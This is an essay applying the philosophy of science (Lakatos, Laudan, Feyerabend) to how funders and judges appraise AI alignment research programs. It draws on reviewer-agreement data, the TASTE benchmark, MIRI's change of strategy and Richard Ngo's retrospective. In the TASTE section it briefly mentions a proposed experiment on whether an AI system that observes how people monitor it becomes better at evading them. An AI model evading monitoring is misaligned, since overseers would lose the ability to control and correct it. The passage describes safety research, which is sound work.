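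Supporters of integrated information theory and of a rival, global workspace theory, agreed on predictions before a large joint experiment. The results, published in 2025, confirmed some predictions of each theory and contradicted others, and neither side gave up its theory. More than a hundred researchers had already signed a letter in 2023 calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Lakatos required only that some of a program's new predictions prove true, so a judge could call both theories progressive, and his criterion is little help in choosing between them.

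### Whether scientists judge theories this way

Philosophers have also asked whether past scientists used anything like these criteria. Laudan helped organize the largest study of this question, *Scrutinizing Science*, which he published with Arthur Donovan and Rachel Laudan in 1988. They restated claims by Kuhn, Lakatos, Laudan and others in neutral language, using "guiding assumptions", for instance, in place of paradigms, hard cores and research traditions. Researchers then compared some of the claims with sixteen episodes from the history of science, including Galileo's defense of Copernicus, the chemical revolution and plate tectonics.

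The case studies didn't fully support any philosopher's account, and they gave only limited support to the idea that scientists insist on new predictions. Stephen Brush found something similar in 1989 when he studied how physicists had received Einstein's theory of gravity. They mostly gave the bending of starlight no extra weight for having been predicted in advance, and some thought Mercury's orbit was the better evidence.

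These findings are a problem for Lakatos's account as a description of science. They matter less to a funder, because the scientists may have judged badly, or judged well for reasons that don't apply to alignment. The case studies also can't show whether judges agree, since usually only one researcher studied each episode. If three historians had independently scored the chemical revolution against the same list of claims, we would know much more about how reliable these verdicts are.

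Surveys have a similar limit. In 2022 Samuel Schindler published a survey of how much natural scientists, social scientists and philosophers valued various virtues of theories. But Kuhn expected scientists to share the values and still disagree about how to apply and weigh them. A survey could test his view only if respondents applied the values to the same theories.

Meehl proposed comparing the early features of past theories with their later fate. This would be more useful than testing whether judges agree, because it would test whether the criteria predict success. He suggested counting a theory as successful if it was securely established after about fifty years. Agreement would still matter, because somebody has to score each theory's early novelty or simplicity. If two scorers can't agree on how novel theories were in 1850, a weak correlation between novelty and status in 1900 might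 mean only that they measured novelty badly.

### How often ordinary reviewers agree

To be useful, the philosophers' criteria have to produce more agreement than reviewers reach now, but not perfect agreement. Two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, show how well current reviewing works. Reviewers there write comments and give scores, usually considering quality, clarity, originality and significance.

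In 2014 the conference's program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23% of them.

Because most papers get rejected, even two committees that each accepted 23% of the papers at random would disagree on about 35% of them (2 × 0.23 × 0.77). Real committees disagreed only about a quarter to a third less often than that. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it roughly half the time.

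Cortes and Lawrence later followed up on the 2014 submissions and found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citation counts among accepted papers. Citations are a poor measure of quality, and few low-scoring papers were accepted, which makes a correlation harder to find. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that reviewers can rank good work finely.

### Agreement about safety proposals

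An experiment on AI safety research gives a lower baseline for agreement. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, wanted to know whether AI models could judge safety research as experienced researchers do, so they first had to find out how much the researchers agreed. They recruited ten people with six months to four years of experience in the field. An AI system wrote 135 proposals for experiments. One was to measure whether a system that can observe how people monitor it, for instance from delays in its responses, becomes better at evading them.

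Four researchers read each proposal, scored it from 1 to 5 and reported their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

| Confidence of the researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
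| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Two people guessing at random would agree half the time, so experienced researchers working alone did hardly better than chance. Discussion didn't help overall, though it seems to have helped when a researcher was strongly confident afterwards, which happened in 65 of the 353 comparisons. If a funder asks a panel to talk until it reaches a consensus, a second panel might therefore reach a different verdict.

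Agreement rose to 83% when Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, but that left fewer than 20 comparisons. They also compared proposals on different topics, which brought the final benchmark to 92 pairs. They estimate that people agree with its labels 77% of the time. That is a fair target for an AI model on these pairs, but it isn't the rate at which safety researchers agree in general, because Baig and colleagues chose pairs where one researcher had been sure of a large difference.

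The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, as a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* worked out. A funder would normally spend longer and might get better agreement.

The recorded discussions are more helpful than the averages for deciding what the philosophers' criteria could improve. Baig and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement:

- Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will carry over to new cases, caused 23%.
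- Different views of importance, tractability and novelty, or of how to combine them, caused 21%.
- One researcher had misread the proposal in 17%.
- One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work in 9%.
- Both found the text confusing in 6%.
- It was unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question that prompted it in 5%.
- Other causes made up the remaining 19%.

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or missing knowledge. Judges would probably catch many of these errors if they had to write down a program's problem, core and rivals, with a dated source for each, before applying any of the philosophers' criteria. Where judges have different expectations, a follower of Lakatos could try to turn them into competing predictions, though somebody would have to run the experiments. Kuhn thought that disagreements like those about importance and how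 to combine criteria would remain. Laudan's table would show where these disagreements are but wouldn't resolve them.

### AI models as judges

In August 2026, AI models' verdicts were not reliable enough for a funder to depend on hundreds of them applying the same criteria. The best model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs. The other models scored within the range expected from coin tosses, which is roughly 40% to 60% for 92 pairs. With little reasoning, Fable 5 scored 48%. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when it compared two proposals and when it scored them one at a time.

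Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on the 18 affected pairs rose by 17 points.

Most models did better when they could read the scoring guide that the researchers had used. Fable 5's accuracy, for example, rose from 46% to 60%. The comparison used the same judge and the same proposals with and without explicit criteria, but it shows only that the guide helped models imitate people who had used it. It is not evidence that those people were right, or that Lakatos's criteria would help in the same way.

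The comparison with the human baseline is also uneven, because the researchers had talked to each other before settling on their labels and the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators conceded in the comments on the post that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

Low scores here don't mean that models lack research judgment in general. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured that judgment by results. A model designed a series of experiments on a fixed problem, another system ran them, and the score depended on how much computing the model needed to match the best human expert. Across eight AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently as the expert (95% range 1.15 to 4.37).

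The two benchmarks measure different abilities, since Sherburn's models didn't have to choose the problem. But when an experiment has a measurable result, a judge can be right even if judges disagree beforehand. Most questions about a formal program have no such result yet, so agreement among careful judges is one of the few things that can be measured.

### A comparison worth making

Nobody in these studies rated the same alignment programs with and without the philosophers' criteria. Funders could run that experiment fairly cheaply. They might recruit forty people who can follow the mathematics, give them all the same papers, and first ask them to judge the programs by their usual method. Half of the judges, chosen at random, would then use the philosophers' criteria, while the rest would fill in an ordinary scorecard of the same length. The scorecard group would help show whether any improvement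 in agreement came just from reading the papers again.

The experimenters would need to correct for agreement by chance, as with the conference committees. If two judges each call nine programs in ten progressive, they will agree on 82% even if they choose at random. Chance agreement could easily be high on Lakatos's test, because all four programs examined here earned some version of "theoretically progressive".

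There may also be too few programs to test whether a method improves agreement. Detecting a rise from 53% to 68% with reasonable reliability takes about 160 independent comparisons for each method, but four programs make only six pairs, and twelve make 66. Judges could instead rate individual changes, such as each repair to debate or each new design for the shutdown problem. A change also has a date and a known motive, which makes it easier to say what would count as a new prediction.

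Half of the judges in each group should receive a written boundary and hard core for every program, while the other half work these out themselves. Vasquez and his critics disagreed mostly about these, as did Sharkey and Shai when they argued over whether a new interpretability method was a new paradigm. If the judges who receive them agree much more often, whichever scorecard they use, funders would gain more from settling the boundary first than from choosing between Lakatos, Laudan and Kuhn.

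## When to judge, and what a verdict allows one to do

Two judges can agree that a program is degenerating and still disagree about whether anyone should stop working on it. Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's close friend and critic, thought this was a fatal gap in Lakatos's method.

### Feyerabend's dilemma

Lakatos gives a theory time to develop before judging it, but he doesn't specify how much. Feyerabend objected, in an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), that without a time limit nobody ever has to act on a bad verdict. But if a limit is set, a critic can always ask, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?", since what looks like decline may be the beginning of a long advance.

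The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a dilemma about what should follow from a bad verdict. If scientists should leave the program and funders should stop funding it, some programs that would have recovered will end, and Lakatos will have ruled out good science, which is what he accused Popper of doing. If nothing follows, people can use Lakatos's criteria to call a program bad, but not to justify leaving it or cutting its funding.

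In his essay in the same book, Lakatos described a program that a strict time limit might have ended. Some energy seemed to vanish when certain atomic nuclei decayed. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle, the neutrino, carried it away, and Enrico Fermi built a theory on this idea in 1933–34. The best data at the time, from the isotope radium E, contradicted Fermi's theory. Lakatos found no serious sign of progress by 1936, when Niels Bohr publicly backed the theory, and thought Bohr had done so too early. But radium E turned out to be a very unusual case, and physicists detected neutrinos in 1956.

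Lakatos replied to Feyerabend in a 1971 essay, now in the *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, arguing that Feyerabend and Kuhn had confused appraising a program with advising people what to do. He thought scientists could reasonably stay with a degenerating program even after a rival had overtaken it, because taking a risk is reasonable if they don't deceive themselves about it. But he said they must not deny the program's poor record, and that the records of rival programs should always be public.

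In the same passage, however, Lakatos did advise journal editors to refuse papers from such a program and research foundations to refuse it money, so its members could mostly continue only in private. He added that these decisions take common sense and should be open to appeal. Even so, this brings back the first half of the dilemma for anyone who lives on grants. A professor with a permanent job can carry on with pencil and paper, but a researcher at a nonprofit with one main funder probably can't.

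In the last six years of his life, Lakatos saw drafts of Feyerabend's argument. In his surviving letters he cheerfully threatens to refute Feyerabend but gives no counterargument. Musgrave tried to supply one in *Method or Madness?* (1976). Forty years later he co-wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, which still describes the problem as open. A general rule seems unlikely to solve it, because programs take such different lengths of time to recover. Any fixed time limit will be too short for some of them, and a rule without a limit can't require anyone to stop working on a program.

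### A verdict that looked wrong thirteen years later

*Progress and degeneration in the 'IQ debate'* (Urbach, 1974) applied Lakatos's test to two research programs that were trying to explain why some groups of people score higher than others on IQ tests. The environmental program looked for causes in people's surroundings, and the hereditarian program in their genes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lakatos encouraged Urbach and worked with him on the paper, which judged the environmental program to be degenerating compared with its rival.

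In 1987 James Flynn reported that IQ scores in fourteen countries had risen by 5 to 25 points within a generation. The higher scorers were the children and grandchildren of the lower scorers, so genes could not explain the difference. This showed that the environment could produce gaps that large, though it didn't prove that the environment explained any particular gap between groups living at the same time. The environmentalist program, which was supposedly degenerating, moved into the lead.

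Lakatos made a similar misjudgment about physics. *Lakatos, Reason and History* quotes a passage in which he listed medieval "science", the particle physics of his own day and environmental theories of intelligence as work that might fail a philosopher's criteria. Physicists were then completing what they now call the Standard Model, and they kept confirming its predictions, up to the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such verdicts fail, but particle physics and environmental theories of intelligence were the only current programs on his list.

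A defender of Lakatos can fairly say that Urbach was judging the record as it stood in 1974 and that the method allows for comebacks, but that wouldn't have helped a researcher who had lost a grant because of the verdict. Some of the evidence was already available in 1948, when Read Tuddenham reported that American soldiers in the Second World War scored far higher on an intelligence test than those in the First. Before acting on an unfavorable verdict, a judge should ask whether there is relevant evidence that nobody in the program has looked at.

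### When nobody can run the test

In some fields, the evidence is out of reach for reasons that have nothing to do with the quality of the theory. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, proposes a third verdict for these cases. A program is stagnant, and neither progressive nor degenerating, if it meets four conditions:

1. People in the field agree that it has gone too long without empirical progress.
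2. No rival is making progress on the same problems.
3. An outside limit, such as the cost of equipment, prevents the tests. Failed predictions and badly posed problems don't count as outside limits.
4. The problem is important enough that many people still want to work on it.

Branahl's main example is the search for particles beyond the Standard Model. Present colliders reach energies of about 10⁴ GeV, but some of the proposed particles would need about 10¹⁵ GeV, a hundred billion times as much. The next large collider might reach 10⁵ GeV in about forty years. So one of the existing theories could already be right without anyone being able to tell.

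A stagnant program differs from one that is merely untested. Part of debate is untested, because several teams could plant errors in stable arguments to see whether random checks find them, but nobody has yet. Logical induction fails the third condition because its definition, rather than a shortage of equipment, prevents any finite test from counting against it. The best candidate in alignment for meeting the conditions is theory about systems much more capable than people, since nobody can safely build one to experiment on. Even there, a skeptic could appeal to the second condition and argue that experimental researchers are making progress on the same problem.

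The first and fourth conditions are less useful to a funder. Branahl gives no figure for how long is too long, leaving that to each discipline's judgment, and concedes that "whatever one postulates, Feyerabend wins." The signs that a problem is important include continued funding and a new generation of researchers, so a funder who relied on them would be supporting the program because funders already support it.

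Branahl also suggests that theorists in a stagnant program can reasonably carry on, but that governments might "watch and wait" before spending some $20 billion on a new collider. Most alignment theory needs only salaries and some computing, so the same reasoning usually favors letting it continue on a small scale.

### Accepting a theory and working on it

Laudan avoided part of the dilemma by separating acceptance from pursuit. In *Progress and Its Problems* he argued that people should accept the research tradition with the best balance of solved to unsolved problems. But he thought it was always reasonable to pursue a tradition that was improving faster than its rivals, even if it was still behind. John Dalton's atomic theory, for example, at first explained much less than the established chemistry. It quickly explained why substances combine in fixed proportions, though, so chemists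 had good reason to work on it before accepting it.

Suppose two programs have these balances:

| Year | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 27 | 2 |
| 2025 | 28 | 12 |
| 2026 | 30 | 12 |

A designer who needs a theory in 2026 should use A, which leads by 18 points. But since 2021, A has gained only 3 points and B has gained 10, so a researcher deciding what to work on has good reason to choose B. If both theories continue at those rates, B will catch up in about thirteen years.

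Laudan's advice about which program to pursue depends on the period over which progress is measured, and he left that choice to the judge. Over the last year alone, A gained 2 points and B gained none, so by that measure A is the one to pursue. The rule also gives no reason to pursue a program that has stalled but is about to recover. If Urbach was right about the environmental program's record in 1974, it was behind its rival and improving more slowly, so the rule would have favored the rival.

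A funder can also shrink a program without ending it. Suppose a degenerating program has twenty researchers, who would cost $20 million over five years and have a 10% chance of a result worth $100 million. The expected return is $10 million, or half the cost. If two of the researchers would cost $2 million and have a 5% chance of the same result, their expected return would be $5 million, so the funder should keep those two.

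A bad verdict then has real consequences, but the program can still recover. After five years, one could still raise Feyerabend's objection and ask why the two researchers shouldn't have five more years, and the percentages are guesses. But a mistake about two researchers does much less harm than a mistake about twenty.

### Leaving theory, and paying for it

MIRI (2025) says it focused mainly on technical research from 2000 to about 2022. It now mainly tries to warn the public and governments that the race to build superintelligent AI is heading for disaster, though it still supports a little technical alignment research. Its projected budget for 2026 was about $8 million, including $2.3 million for research, a category that includes most of its governance work.

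This change of course was not a verdict that the theory was degenerating. The hard core of the 2014 agenda was the assumption that certain theoretical insights have to come before the technology. Someone who still believes this, but thinks the technology will arrive first, has good reason to try to delay it. MIRI could therefore stop most of the research without giving up that assumption.

When a forum user asked which of MIRI's projects had succeeded, an employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations work "a slam dunk at the time". The employee said that the team had produced a lot of good research and that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also defended a large research push in 2020 and 2021 as the right bet, while admitting that it had led to essentially nothing.

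That admission is what Lakatos asked of people in a failing program. The claim about agent foundations is harder to assess. Influence on other people's discussions is a kind of fruitfulness, but it isn't a confirmed prediction or a solved problem, and the person judging it was an insider. The forum user had also asked how MIRI could tell that a project had succeeded. The employee gave no test, but said that MIRI's estimates of a project's chances seem fairly accurate. Outsiders could check this if MIRI published those estimates, as it did with its predictions for 2015 to 2017.

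MIRI thinks there is too little time for the theory, but other people have left speculative work because they see too little need for it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he thought present methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more of it. A judge could accept either view and still call the theory progressive.

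Some funders have meanwhile increased their support. In July 2025 UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund whose research agenda includes complexity theory. By February 2026 it had grown to about £27 million, with money from OpenAI and others. In Laudan's terms, funding this work is a decision about pursuit, because none of the four programs examined here has yet produced a safe design that anyone could adopt. Funding an institution does not necessarily mean funding a theoretical program. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered MIRI $1.6 million in 2025 if other donors matched it, but by then little of MIRI's work was theory.

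### Ngo's retrospective

Richard Ngo, who pressed Yudkowsky for advance predictions in 2021, now thinks the field gave up on theory too easily. In a 2026 retrospective, he argued that alignment began as an attempt to develop a new science and turned into a mixture of improving existing systems and seeking influence. He thinks agent foundations is the only part of the field that still consistently aims at deep scientific progress, though he sees some of it in mechanistic interpretability. Ngo works on agent foundations himself and says readers could suspect him of promoting his own work. He also says he was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety.

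Ngo puts much of the blame on Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. He says it gave $3.75 million to MIRI, almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. One of its staff explained at the time that agent foundations had little support among AI researchers. Ngo objects that most of those researchers did not yet take the risks of very capable AI seriously. Popularity among them was a poor measure of progress, but it may have been a better measure of whether a grant would attract new people to the field, which was part of the funder's reasoning.

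Several people replied that little had come of agent foundations. One early contributor called it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy with little connection to current AI systems. Another critic thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those in physics, so any neat theory would need wildly unrealistic assumptions.

Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. Before somebody finds a simple theory, he argued, it is hard to tell a messy subject from one that nobody understands yet. He is right that a lack of results can't settle whether a simple theory exists. But his examples are all successes, and he accepts that some subjects have stayed messy. To estimate the chances for agent foundations, we would also have to count the failed searches for simple laws and allow for how few people have worked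 on agent foundations.

Another reply credited the rival program with better predictions, because its members had expected that people could get close to human-level AI with existing methods and no new theory of intelligence. Ngo agreed that this prediction had held up, and Lakatos would count it in the rival's favor. But Ngo distinguished the prediction from the research strategy that went with it. MIRI's hard core was also a claim about what safety requires, and people can build a capable system without knowing how to make it safe.

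Part of Ngo's case doesn't depend on how much progress agent foundations has made. His second post, *What just happened?*, argues that alignment researchers played a major role in making AI more capable, and that this helped the three leading companies in their race. If he is right, a program can solve problems quickly and still do harm. Lakatos and Laudan didn't include harm in their criteria because they weren't trying to judge research that might be dangerous. A funder who accepts Ngo's argument could reasonably prefer a slower theoretical program that is less likely to speed up the race, though some of Ngo's readers doubted that theoretical insights would be any safer.

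### What a short deadline changes

A deadline supplies the time limit that Lakatos left out. Flynn's results came thirteen years after Urbach's verdict, and physicists detected neutrinos more than twenty years after Fermi proposed his theory. Neither recovery would have come in time if the results had been needed within five years. In the earlier example, program A would reach 33 points and program B only 22 after five more years at the same rates, so a designer who had to choose then would still use A.

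Since nobody knows the deadline, a funder has to work with probabilities. Suppose program C needs ten years and has a 30% chance of a result worth 100 units, while program D needs three years and has a 60% chance of a result worth 20. Without a deadline, C is worth 30 and D is worth 12. Now suppose results are useful only if they come before very capable systems do, and there is an 80% chance of having at least three years and a 20% chance of having at least ten. C is then worth 6 and D 9.6, so the ranking reverses without any new evidence about either program.

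C would move ahead again if the chance of having ten years rose above 32%. MIRI is in effect trying to raise that chance by campaigning for an international halt. C would also look better if it produced something useful along the way, such as an impossibility proof.

A funder should also write down what the deadline is for. Ngo complains that fear of short timelines keeps people from working out what the timelines lead to. A theory of supervision might come too late for one kind of system but still be badly needed before a more capable one arrives.

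If AI systems do more of the research, C might need less than ten years. If it needed three, it would be worth 24 in the same example. But using AI this way could also bring the deadline closer. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response to Ngo, quotes his list of strategies he thinks will repeat the field's mistakes. One is alignment research that closely resembles work on making AI more capable, and his main example is building automated alignment researchers.
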